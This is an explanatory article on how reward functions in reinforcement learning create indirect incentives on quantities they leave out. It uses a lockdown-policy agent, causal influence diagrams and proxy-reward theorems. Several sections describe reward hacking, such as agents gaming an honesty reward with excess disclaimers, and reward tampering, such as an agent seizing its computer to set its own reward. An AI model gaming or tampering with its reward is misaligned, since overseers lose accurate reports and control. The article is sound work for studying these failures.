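# Indirect Incentives in Reward Functions: How Penalising One Quantity Changes Another

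## What a reward function asks for, named and unnamed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision the program receives a number, and training adjusts the program to maximise the total of these numbers. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. Researchers have used reinforcement learning in simulators to dose insulin, control cars on a highway and set lockdown rules in a pandemic.

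A reward function measures only a few quantities, but the decisions it shapes affect many more. For example, a reward that penalises long car journeys also favours routes without traffic jams, even though it does not measure traffic. This is an indirect incentive, which arises when rewarding or penalising one quantity puts pressure on a linked quantity that the reward function does not measure. Designers depend on indirect incentives because nobody can list everything that matters about a car journey or a lockdown, but they also produce behaviour that designers neither wanted nor foresaw.

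### Policies, returns and weights

The program that makes the decisions is the agent, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. When the agent follows its policy from a starting situation to the end of the task, the complete run of situations and actions is a trajectory. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the arithmetic that connects these ideas. At each step the reward function R takes the current situation s, the action a and the situation that follows, and gives a number. The return G of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers:

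G = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … 

Chance affects most tasks, so the same policy can produce many different trajectories, and training aims for a high average return. An agent will therefore accept a poor reward now if that prevents worse ones later in the run.

In a common design, the reward function is a sum of terms, each a measured quantity multiplied by a weight. A negative weight makes the term a penalty. If a designer doubles all the weights, every return doubles but the ranking of trajectories stays the same. As Shi and Knox (2026) note in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, the overall scale is irrelevant, so only the proportions between the weights matter.

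Those proportions set the trade-offs between outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, explain in plain words that one lockdown reward penalises an extra 1% of the population in critical condition as much as the strictest level of rules. A health official who thinks the penalty for critical cases is far too low can object to it without knowing how to program, which would be much harder with only a list of weights.

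### An agent that sets lockdown rules

Consider an agent that sets lockdown rules for a town, a simplified version of one that Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020) trained for *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*. The rules come in stages, from stage 0 (no restrictions) to stage 4 (the strictest), and each day the agent can move up a stage, move down a stage or stay. Its reward function has two terms, both of them penalties:

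R = −(p × hospital overload) − (q × stage)

Hospital overload is the number of critically ill patients beyond the hospital's capacity, and p and q are positive weights. Overload and stage are the named quantities. Store closures appear nowhere in the formula, which makes them an unnamed quantity. Yet the agent's decisions determine which stores open, because stricter stages close more of them. (In the original simulator, hair salons close from stage 2 and retail stores only at stage 4.)

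Both terms bear on closures, in opposite directions. The stage penalty discourages closures, because an agent that avoids strict stages also leaves stores open. The overload penalty encourages them, because people who do not meet in stores do not infect each other there, and fewer infections mean fewer critical patients. Stricter rules raise the return only when

p × (overload avoided over the rest of the run) > q × (stages added over the rest of the run)

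or, put differently, when each added day at one stage higher avoids more than q/p units of overload. Whoever picked the two weights has thus decided how readily the town closes its stores, perhaps without thinking about stores at all.

The outcome also depends on how many people are infected. When few are, closing stores prevents little overload, so the stage penalty outweighs the benefit. As infections rise, the agent may close stores while the hospital still has plenty of empty beds, because the return includes the overload that today's infections would cause later.

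### Means, by-products and shared resources

An indirect incentive can reach an unnamed quantity through three channels. One is when the quantity is a means to a better score. The overload penalty gives the agent a reason to close stores because closures reduce contacts, which reduces infections and keeps the hospital below capacity. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, formalised this idea as a control incentive, in which the decision affects the agent's score through that quantity. Their example is a lecturer who wants good test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has a control incentive on attendance, because the decision changes attendance and attendance changes results. The lecturer has no control incentive on student illness, which affects attendance but which the lecturer can't change.

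The stage penalty, by contrast, keeps stores open only as a by-product, because the reward depends on the stage, and stores are open when the stage is low. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives a similar example. Exercise improves fitness and also dirties gym clothes, but dirtying the clothes some other way doesn't improve fitness, so someone who wants to be fit has no reason to do that.

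Means and by-products are easy to confuse because both change whenever the agent acts. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test that separates them. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, so the payment was his purpose. He would still start it if Alice's car were going to burn anyway, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

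The test classifies one pressure on stores as a means and the other as a by-product. Suppose the agent has chosen stage 4, and that stores would be certain to close under stage 1 as well. If closures are what keeps infection down, stage 1 would then achieve the same result with a smaller stage penalty, and the agent would prefer it, so closures were a means. Now suppose the agent has chosen stage 0, and that stores would be certain to stay open under stage 4 too. Stage 4 would still be worse than stage 0 because of its penalty, so open stores were a by-product. Stage 4 also closes offices, so the agent may have several reasons for choosing it. Ward and colleagues allow for this by applying the test to a set of outcomes together, provided that the set contains nothing superfluous.

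The remaining channel is a shared resource, a limited supply that affects both named and unnamed quantities. Suppose the lockdown agent also divides a fixed number of nurses between intensive care and routine surgery. The overload penalty then leads the agent to move nurses into intensive care, and the waiting list for surgery grows. The longer list does not improve the agent's score. The penalty affects the list only because nurses are scarce, so hiring more would weaken the effect.

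Designers benefit from knowing which channel is at work. Pressure on a means persists even when one way of achieving it is blocked. If the town exempts bookshops from the rules, for example, the agent still has a reason to close other stores, or to close them sooner. A by-product lasts only as long as its link to the named quantity. If officials rewrote the rules so that stores closed at stage 1 instead of stage 4, the stage penalty would protect stores far less than before, even though the reward function would look the same.

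### Direction and size

Many indirect incentives are intended. Kompella and colleagues penalised the stage because they wanted to keep the economy as unrestricted as possible. Shi and Knox recommend this approach. In their procedure, a designer who starts with "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" asks why each matters, concludes that the goal is to save time, and rewards quick trips. The car then avoids traffic that would slow it down, but sits through a short jam when the detour would take longer. A direct penalty on traffic might have made it take the detour anyway.

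Other indirect incentives are harmless. A lockdown agent affects how many people pay for parking in the town centre, and few designers would want to correct for that.

Harmful reward functions often look sensible. Knox and colleagues discuss a driving reward that penalises lane changes, presumably to encourage steady driving. The penalty also discourages a car from moving to a lane farther from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a pandemic simulation in which the reward covers health and economic outcomes but omits the political cost of aggressive restrictions. The resulting policy keeps a high level of lockdown even when infection rates are low. One of the insulin rewards in the study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues penalises the cost of insulin, low blood sugar and the patient's death. The first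 two penalties favour smaller doses, and high blood sugar is penalised only if it kills the patient.

An incentive can also have the right direction but the wrong strength. The stage penalty protects stores, but if q is too small compared with the harm that closures do to shopkeepers and customers, stores will close for slight improvements at the hospital. If q is too large, the hospital will overflow. Kompella and colleagues called their scale for the stages arbitrary and said that real policy makers would need values reflecting actual economic costs. Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*. Their controllers weigh the load on intensive care against a cost for each of four levels of intervention, and the team set those costs by running simulation experiments and consulting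 epidemiological experts. A single figure still represents all the social and economic effects of each level, including closed stores.

A quantity's presence in the formula is therefore a poor guide to whether the reward function creates the right incentive for it. A designer has to check whether the combined pressure on the quantity has the right direction and roughly the right strength.

### Reward hacking and reward tampering

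Indirect incentives overlap with reward hacking, a better-known problem, but the two need separate names. The difference between them depends on the distinction between true and proxy rewards, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) states formally. The true reward expresses what the designer prefers. It is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent trains on a proxy reward that approximates it. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true one.

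*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard case. Researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. The researchers had relied on an intended indirect incentive, because they named only height in the reward and expected the arm to stack the blocks to achieve it.

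*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) attributes this sort of hacking to omissions in the stated requirements or in the designer's model of the environment, and notes that the agent need not deceive anyone. Such hacking also occurs outside toy problems. According to *CheatBench* (2026), a study from the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned, among other things, to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

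An indirect incentive, by contrast, is a pressure that exists before anyone trains an agent. It may lead to reward hacking or to exactly the behaviour the designer hoped for. For example, a lockdown agent that leaves stores open because of the stage penalty is not reward hacking.

Reward tampering is a separate problem, in which the agent interferes with the reward itself or with whatever represents the designer's wishes in the world. Krakovna and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. The lockdown agent would be tampering if it overwrote the stored values of p and q. Closing stores to keep the hospital below capacity is not tampering, even if the closures are unwelcome, because it leaves the reward function unchanged. The boundary is less clear when the objective is to satisfy people's preferences.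 A navigation system could satisfy its users by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach, and Krakovna and colleagues count the nudging as tampering.

### Why indifference does not keep a quantity still

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argue in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective focused on one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others. In their example, a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, so it will probably knock over a vase of water that stands in its way. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and listing every such possibility in advance may not be feasible.

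An agent that is indifferent to the vase can still have reason to break it, because leaving a quantity out of the reward function gives it a weight of zero. The agent then gains by giving up any amount of that quantity for any improvement in a named one. Amodei and colleagues warn of major disruption in return for "even a tiny advantage" in the task. If speed counts towards the reward, the robot loses reward by taking a second to steer round the vase, but loses none by breaking it. An unnamed quantity is safe from this pressure only if preserving it does not reduce the agent's reward, and this condition is hard to meet because most tasks draw on the same time, space and money.

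An unnamed quantity can drift even when changing it gains the agent nothing. If the agent picks up a habit that changes the quantity, the reward is the same with or without the habit, so training does not remove it. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, found this gap in two automated graders for software agents, whose verdicts also serve as training rewards. Both graders check that the requested change happened but do not reliably check that nothing else changed.

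Amodei and colleagues argued that side effects would be bad on average because the present state of the world partly reflects what people want, and disruption moves the world away from that. They did not measure this, but it is a reasonable presumption about quantities the designer has not considered. It does not settle individual cases. For example, store closures have a weight of zero in the lockdown reward, yet the stage penalty still protects stores. In their list of checks for reward functions, Knox and colleagues treat a missing outcome only as a warning, but they consider it a definite fault if a reward function ranks trajectories contrary to a clear human consensus.

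## Theory: which unnamed quantities an agent gains by changing

Before training an agent, designers can often find out which unnamed quantities it could gain by changing. They draw a causal influence diagram, which shows what the agent's decision affects and how those effects reach the reward, and then follow the arrows. This method can rule out an incentive with certainty, but designers need numbers to work out how strong an incentive is and whether the agent would gain by raising or lowering the quantity.

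### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. The decision node is the agent's choice. Utility nodes are the quantities the agent should maximise, which in reinforcement learning are rewards. Ordinary nodes are everything else the designer thinks relevant. An arrow into the decision node means the agent observes that quantity before it chooses. Any other arrow means the first node directly affects the second. Arrows never form a loop or leave a utility node.

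*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes a Mr Jones, who sees the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived, then decides whether to water his lawn with a sprinkler. His utility is the greenness of the grass. In the causal diagram, arrows run from the sprinkler to the grass and from the weather to both the grass and the forecast. Arrows also run from the forecast and the newspaper to his decision, because he sees both.

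A diagram contains no numbers, so to calculate anything, the designer has to add a formula for each node and probabilities for the chance events. This turns the diagram into a structural causal influence model. Many models fit the same diagram. For example, the diagram has an arrow from the sprinkler to the grass whether heavy watering improves Mr Jones's grass or drowns it.

### Control incentives

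Carey, Langlois, Everitt and Legg, whose 2020 paper supplied the example of the lecturer, defined a control incentive by comparing two averages. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity X if, under every optimal policy, there is some observation o and some alternative decision d for which

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

The right side is the average utility the agent gets from the decision it actually makes after observing o. On the left, X_d is the value X would have taken if the agent had chosen d instead, and U(X_d) is the utility when X takes that value but everything else still follows from the actual decision.

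Everitt and colleagues offer a more intuitive version, in which the agent has two hypothetical copies of its decision. The first affects the world only through X, and the second affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, there is a control incentive on X. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls essentially the same idea an "instrumental control incentive", and later work has kept that name.

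For example, suppose the lecturer is deciding whether to put a lecture online, and 80% of students attend if it stays offline but 50% attend if it goes online. The average mark is 40, plus 0.4 for each percentage point of attendance, plus 6 if students have a recording to replay. This gives 40 + 32 = 72 offline and 40 + 20 + 6 = 66 online, so the lecturer keeps the lecture offline.

If the changed decision affects only attendance, attendance drops to 50% but there is still no recording, so the average mark is 60. This differs from 72, so the lecturer has a control incentive on attendance. The same test for illness leaves the mark at 72, because just as many students fall ill whether or not the lecture is online. The lecturer therefore has no control incentive on illness.

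The lecturer would still benefit from healthier students. Everitt and colleagues call this benefit "value of control" and distinguish it from a control incentive, because an agent can value control it doesn't have. Mr Jones would like to control the weather, for example, but his sprinkler has no effect on it. A control incentive requires both a benefit and the ability to obtain it, so an agent can gain new control incentives when somebody expands its powers. If the university let the lecturer hand out masks, the lecturer would have a control incentive on illness, even with the same wish for good marks.

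The definition is awkward because it requires only that the two averages differ, so it also covers losses that the agent accepts for the sake of something else. Suppose that a recording adds 20 to the average mark instead of 6. Going online now gives an average mark of 80, against 72 otherwise, so the lecturer goes online and attendance falls. Restoring attendance to 80% while keeping the recording would raise the mark to 92. There is still a control incentive on attendance, even though the fall in attendance lowers the mark rather than helping to raise it.

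The test that Ward and colleagues applied to the garage fire handles this case better. By this test, the recording was the lecturer's purpose in going online, because if students were going to have a recording anyway, staying offline would give 92 and the lecturer would have no reason to switch. The fall in attendance was not a purpose, because if attendance were going to fall to 50% anyway, staying offline would give only 60 and the lecturer would still prefer to go online.

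Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds a reverse version of this test, which takes away the agent's control over one quantity and checks whether its choice is then no better than the alternative. Without the recording, going online would give only 60, compared with 72 for staying offline, so the recording counts as the purpose under this version too.

### The graphical test

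Designers seldom have numbers like these in advance, but they may know what affects what, which is all the graphical test for a control incentive requires. A control incentive on X is possible if the arrows lead from the decision node through X to a utility node, and impossible otherwise, whatever the numbers are.

A missing route rules it out because either the decision does not affect X or X does not affect utility. If the decision does not affect X, X takes the same value under any alternative decision, so the two averages are equal. If X does not affect utility, a different value of X makes no difference to the agent.

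The proof in the other direction constructs a model in which the incentive exists. For any diagram with a route from the decision through X to utility, the model limits every quantity on the route to 0 or 1 and has each one after the decision copy the one before it. The agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If X took the value it would have had under a choice of 0, the later quantities would copy that 0 and the utility would be 0. So every diagram with such a route fits at least one model with a control incentive, and no test based on the arrows alone could rule out more cases.

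In the lecture example, the route goes from the decision through attendance to marks. Illness has an arrow into attendance, but no arrow leads from the decision to illness, so illness fails the test.

Carey applies the test to a system that recommends posts and receives reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the opinions lie on a path from the decision to the reward even though the reward function does not include them. The system could increase its reward by showing posts that provoke strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict.

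### By-products and impact incentives

By-products fail the graphical test because they do not affect the agent's score. Carey's thesis, which contains a longer version of the work on control incentives, defines an "impact incentive" that also covers them. The definition compares the agent with a baseline policy chosen by the analyst. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy can move X more than a chosen distance from its value under the baseline, whether or not the change helps the agent.

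The corresponding graphical test is easier to satisfy. The decision must have a path to X and a path to a utility node, but these can be separate. Someone who exercises to get fit can therefore have an impact incentive on dirty gym clothes without a control incentive on them. The path to utility is necessary because an agent whose decision doesn't affect its utility has no reason to depart from the baseline.

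This difference affects what a designer should do about an unwanted change. To keep a recommender from manipulating opinions for clicks, Carey suggests rewarding it for the clicks the user would have made after seeing posts that leave opinions alone. Changing the user's opinions would then earn the recommender nothing. However, nobody can observe these hypothetical clicks, so the designer would have to estimate them. Opinions could also still change as a side effect, so this remedy works only for quantities that an agent is unlikely to disturb by accident.

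A designer who wants to prevent any drift can penalise the distance between the user's opinions and a baseline. Carey points out that this penalty creates a control incentive where there may have been none, because opinions now affect the score. The recommender can then score higher by holding opinions near the baseline, even against outside influences. It might suppress posts by political extremists, which some designers would want and others would find alarming.

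### The lockdown agent as a diagram

The lockdown agent from the previous section chooses a stage, and its two reward terms are the utility nodes:

```
                     +--> stage penalty
                     |
stage (decision) ----+--> store closures ---+
                     |                      +--> infections --> overload --> overload penalty
                     +--> other closures ---+
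```

For simplicity, the diagram omits current case numbers, which the agent observes and which also affect later infections.

The arrows support the earlier classification of store closures as a means of reducing the overload penalty but a by-product of the stage penalty. A means must lie on a path to the penalty it reduces. Store closures lie on a path to the overload penalty, but no path leads from them to the stage penalty.

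Whether that effect counts as an impact depends on the baseline. With only the stage penalty, the best policy is to remain at stage 0. This policy keeps many stores open compared with a baseline of permanent stage 4, but changes nothing compared with a baseline of no restrictions. The stage penalty therefore protects stores only in comparison with some stricter policy that the town might otherwise have had.

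The diagram also helps show what happens when officials give the agent more power. Suppose they let it decide which patients the hospital admits, and they measure overload by counting the patients inside. The diagram then has a new route from the agent's decision, through patients turned away, to the overload penalty. The agent could now improve its score by turning away sick people, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

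### A worked example of direction and size

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that the agent makes one choice for the whole run and that its reward is

R = −overload − (w × stage)

This is the earlier lockdown reward with the weight on overload set to 1, so w is the ratio q/p. Suppose closing another tenth of the town's stores reduces overload by 3 units and requires raising the stage by one. Closing them changes the reward by 3 − w, so the agent closes the stores if w is below 3 and leaves them open if w is above 3.

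At w = 2, closing the stores gains the agent 1 unit of reward. But if most infections happened at work, so that closing the stores reduced overload by only 1 unit, the agent would lose 1 unit by closing them and would leave them open. If closures increased overload by leading people to meet in crowded homes, the overload penalty would be another reason to keep the stores open. The reward function and the diagram are the same in all three cases, but the agent's choice depends on how closures affect overload.

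The weight also determines how many stores close. Suppose that closing the first tenth reduces overload by 5 units, the next by 4, the next by 3 and the last by 2. The table shows the change in reward compared with closing no stores.

| Stores closed | Stage | Overload avoided | Change in reward, w = 1 | Change in reward, w = 2.5 | Change in reward, w = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1 | 5 | +4 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
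| Two tenths | 2 | 9 | +7 | +4 | 0 |
| Three tenths | 3 | 12 | +9 | +4.5 | −1.5 |
| Four tenths | 4 | 14 | +10 | +4 | −4 |

The agent closes four tenths of the stores at w = 1, three tenths at any weight between 2 and 3, and one tenth at w = 4.5. A designer who raised w from 2.1 to 2.9 would see no change in the stores and might conclude that the weight hardly mattered. Raising it to 3.1 would reopen a tenth of the stores.

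This protection depends on the link between stores and stages. Suppose the town also lets the agent close individual stores by special order, without raising the stage. Closing a tenth of the stores would then improve the reward by the full reduction in overload, whatever w is, so the agent would close them even to reduce overload by 0.01. Raising w would not help, and it could make things worse by encouraging the agent to replace general rules, which count towards the stage, with special orders, which do not. A penalty on closures would restore the protection, and designers can use a causal graph to choose such penalties from the start.

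### Limits of the graphical test

A route on the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, the route from store closures to the overload penalty exists even when the hospital has enough beds for everyone under any set of rules. Overload is then zero whether stores open or close, so the agent has no control incentive on store closures. Carey notes that nobody has established how often a route comes with an actual incentive. He suggests that a proof might resemble the existing result that variables connected in a certain way on a graph are statistically dependent in almost all models.

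Carey acknowledges, as do Everitt and colleagues, that the test does not measure how strong an incentive is. A recommender that barely affects opinions and one that radicalises its users can have identical diagrams. The diagram also does not show whether the agent uses a quantity as a means or tolerates it as a drawback, because in both cases the quantity lies on a path to utility.

The basic test covers a single decision, but a lockdown agent decides every day, and its incentives at one decision can depend on its policy at the others. Carey illustrates this with a combination lock that opens on 9, 9, where the agent sets each digit in a separate decision. If the agent has set the first digit to 9, it has a control incentive on the second, but if it has set the first to 8, the second doesn't matter because the lock will not open. Likewise, closing stores this week may achieve little if the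 agent will reopen everything next week.

The test can still rule incentives out in such cases. Carey proves that if the analyst treats every decision but one as a chance event and finds no route, there is no control incentive at that decision, whatever the agent does at the others. The analyst can also treat the whole policy as one decision, as in the worked example above. Everitt and colleagues point out that the analyst then can't tell which decision an incentive belongs to.

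The diagram must also have the right arrows, and ordinary data may not be enough to determine them. Carey gives an example with a decision D that is either 0 or 1 and a quantity W that always equals D. In the first model, utility is W + D; in the second, it is 2 × D, so W has no effect. Both models give a utility of 2 when D is 1 and 0 when D is 0, so we cannot tell them apart from records of decisions and results. But the agent has a control incentive on W only in the first model.

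The same problem would arise in a town where stores and offices always closed together. Records might show that infections fall at stricter stages, but not whether closing the stores contributed. To find out, officials would have to vary the two separately, perhaps by letting stores stay open in some districts while offices closed as usual. Diagrams are most useful to a designer who knows what affects what but not how strongly. Carey observes that somebody with abundant experimental data might measure the outcome they care about directly and not need the diagram.

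An agent trained in a simulator responds to the causes and effects in the simulator, which may differ from those in the real town. The diagrams in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) represent the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises, even where the true structure is different. For instance, a simulator might not let residents shop in the next town when local stores close. Closures would then reduce infections more in training than in reality, and the agent would learn to rely on them too much.

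Which quantities an agent gains by changing can depend on which part of a system the analyst treats as the agent. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses actions, and the critic scores them and learns to predict the reward. If the analyst treats the actor as the agent and the critic's score as its utility, the action still affects the state of the world, but the state is not on a route to utility because the score depends directly on the action. Everitt and colleagues note that the actor nevertheless behaves as if it were trying to control the state. It does so because the critic learns to give high scores to actions that lead to rewarding states. A designer who drew only the actor and its score would miss this incentive, so it is safer to include the reward that trains the critic.

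### Whether trained agents pursue reward

The definition of a control incentive refers to optimal policies, which maximise the average return. Alex Turner objected to thinking about trained agents this way in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He argued that reward is a signal that training uses to change an agent, and that the agent need not adopt it as a goal. When a run goes well, training strengthens whatever computation produced the actions. The lockdown agent might learn to raise the stage when cases double, a rule that refers to neither reward nor hospital overload. On this view, it is a mistake to infer a trained agent's goals from its reward function.

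The objection is a good reason not to describe every agent as a seeker of reward, but most of the analysis of indirect incentives still holds. Training favours policies that earn higher returns, so if closing stores at the right time raises the return, training will tend to produce policies that do so, whether or not the agent represents the reward. Turner accepts that reward shapes what an agent learns to do, but disputes the assumption that the agent ends up pursuing reward for its own sake.

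His argument matters more when circumstances change after training. Suppose officials rewrite the rules so that stores close at stage 1 instead of stage 4. An agent that recalculated its expected reward would take the new rules into account, but one that had learned a fixed habit would carry on as before until somebody retrained it. Similarly, the special orders for closing stores are profitable in theory, but training can reinforce them only if the agent tries them. An agent that explores little might never discover them, even though the diagram shows a route.

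More capable agents may behave more as the diagrams predict. Carey discusses a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which implies that an agent able to perform well across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned something about cause and effect in that environment. He adds that real systems are not fully general and do not respond well to every change, so a designer cannot assume that a particular agent has this knowledge.

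## Theory: what happens to outcomes the reward leaves out

A causal diagram can show that an agent might gain by changing a quantity the reward leaves out, but not by how much the agent would change it. Economists have studied a similar problem in employees, whose pay often depends on only part of their work. In their models, employees neglect the unmeasured part when it competes with the measured part. Later models of AI agents make stronger assumptions, under which a quantity the reward leaves out falls as low as it can.

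### Paying for one task out of several

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer can measure output. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test does not measure.

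Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest example is a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is careful. Suppose the contractor will happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and does not mind how those hours are divided between speed and care, so the homeowner can ask for plenty of care. Now the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time. Only the hours spent on speed earn extra money, and both kinds of work are equally tiring, so the contractor spends every hour on speed. If a careless job is worthless, the homeowner ends up with nothing of value. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that, among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a rate for measured performance, the best one in this case sets the rate at zero.

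The result is less extreme when the tasks compete only partly. Suppose a school can measure the teaching of basic skills without error but cannot measure the teaching of thinking skills. The best rate of pay for basic skills is then

B₁ − (B₂ × d)

The right incentive for a measured task is its own value minus the value of whatever it displaces. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, and d is the effort on thinking skills that a teacher drops for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. The best rate of pay for basic skills is then B₁ − dB₂. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 12 and d is a half, the best rate is 4. If d is 1, the best rate is −2, so the school should discourage drilling even though it has some value. If teaching basic skills makes thinking skills easier to teach, d is negative and the school should pay more than 10.

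Weak incentive pay works on people because they will do some unmeasured work anyway. This approach does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because an agent rewarded only for finishing on time has the same best policy whether the reward is large or small.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapted the model to an AI agent that responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the true value of its work. If a quality of the work has true value w and the evaluation rewards it at rate r, the agent gives it a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. An unmeasured quality has r = 0, so its weight is only (1 − λ)w. They proved that an agent with a fixed budget of effort never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured quality, and puts in less whenever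 both the ideal plan and the agent's own plan give every quality some effort.

The agent may not neglect the unmeasured quality entirely. Suppose it has ten hours to divide between two equally valuable qualities, each of which improves with the square root of the hours spent on it. If w and r are 1 and λ is a half, the agent spends eight hours on the measured quality and two on the other, although five on each would be best. It still spends two hours on the unmeasured quality because the first hours spent on a quality improve it the most.

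Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows without bound as agents get more tools, because pairs of tools create new qualities faster than evaluators can measure them. Their assumptions imply that the share of qualities that is measured shrinks towards zero, but not that the distortion grows. In their own model, an agent with no measured qualities, like the contractor on a fixed wage, would divide its effort ideally, because every weight would shrink by the same factor.

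### An agent that sees only some of what matters

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied an agent with no inclination to do unmeasured work. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world. The true reward is the person's utility U, which rises with each attribute. The agent's proxy reward rises with each of J attributes, where J is less than L, and does not depend on the rest.

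Raising one attribute can require lowering another, because a state s of the world is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a function that increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent changes the world gradually, and its proxy reward approaches the highest possible value.

They prove (Theorem 1) that if the world settles into a final state, every unnamed attribute is at its floor in that state. If one were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly, which would reduce the cost and leave the proxy reward unchanged. The agent could then use the room this created to raise a named attribute and increase the proxy reward. The state would therefore not be the best one for the agent, so the process would not have ended there.

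The person may still be better off than before, since the named attributes have risen. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the damage has no limit. For every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and are at least that good, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Loosely, this means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually either break the constraint or fall below the chosen level. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, optimisation will push utility to that level or below, provided that the floor of an unnamed attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary for this guarantee.

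Compactness tends to hold when gains diminish, so that each further increase in a named attribute is worth less or takes more to achieve. Giving up other attributes for it eventually stops benefiting the person, but the agent continues. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example where the condition fails. Two attributes, x and y, can add up to at most 5, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy reward is y. Each unit of x the agent gives up allows another unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the person gains however long the trade continues.

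### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, so utility is the sum of the four. The model represents users' limited attention and the limited screen space by capping the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. For simplicity, suppose that no value can fall below zero.

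The best state for the designers is an equal split, with each attribute at 5. The squares then add up to 4 × 25 = 100, and utility is 20. But well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers reward only the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality. The table shows how the system changes from a starting point with high diversity and well-being.

| Ad revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | Utility |
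|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, raising the proxy reward also raises utility, because the two named attributes are low and the designers gain from increasing them. Past the equal split, utility falls while the proxy reward continues to rise. The last step is the worst trade-off, since the system gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being, 2 points in total, to raise the proxy reward by 0.14.

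Naming more attributes raises the highest utility the system can reach, from 10 with one attribute to 14.1 with two and 17.3 with three. But naming an attribute is not enough if its weight is far too small. If the designers named all four but gave ad revenue and engagement quality ten times the weight of the others, diversity and well-being would end at about 0.7 each and utility at about 15.5.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this for proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but may trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Such a proxy can lead to any outcome in which no attribute could rise without another falling, including the one people like least. In their restaurant example, some proxies that rise with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction still lead the agent to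 sacrifice satisfaction completely. The proof shows that such proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues make clear, not how likely training is to produce one.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Theorem 1 requires strict competition, meaning that lowering any unnamed attribute always frees something the agent can use to increase a named one. This describes the shared-resource channel alone, so the theorem doesn't cover unnamed quantities that help raise the score. Suppose each point of diversity also brought in half a point of ad revenue, because varied recommendations keep users interested. The system would then hold diversity at about 3.3, while well-being, which brings in no revenue, would still fall to zero. An agent with a control incentive on an unnamed quantity may therefore protect it, but only as far as doing so raises the score.

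The harm also depends on the floors and on the starting point. In the recommender, utility can't fall below 14.1 if the system fully optimises the sum of two attributes. Designers who started with all four values at 2, for a utility of 8, would still be better off. Neth makes this objection to Theorem 2, which guarantees a loss only when floors are low enough. He adds that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can clearly do harm even when such a limit exists.

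Neth proposes two conditions instead. The weaker is that every state that is best for the person has at least one unnamed attribute above its floor. If so, fully optimising the proxy cannot lead to a best state. The stronger is that some unnamed attribute is above its floor now, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse for the person than the present one. Full optimisation then leaves the person worse off than doing nothing.

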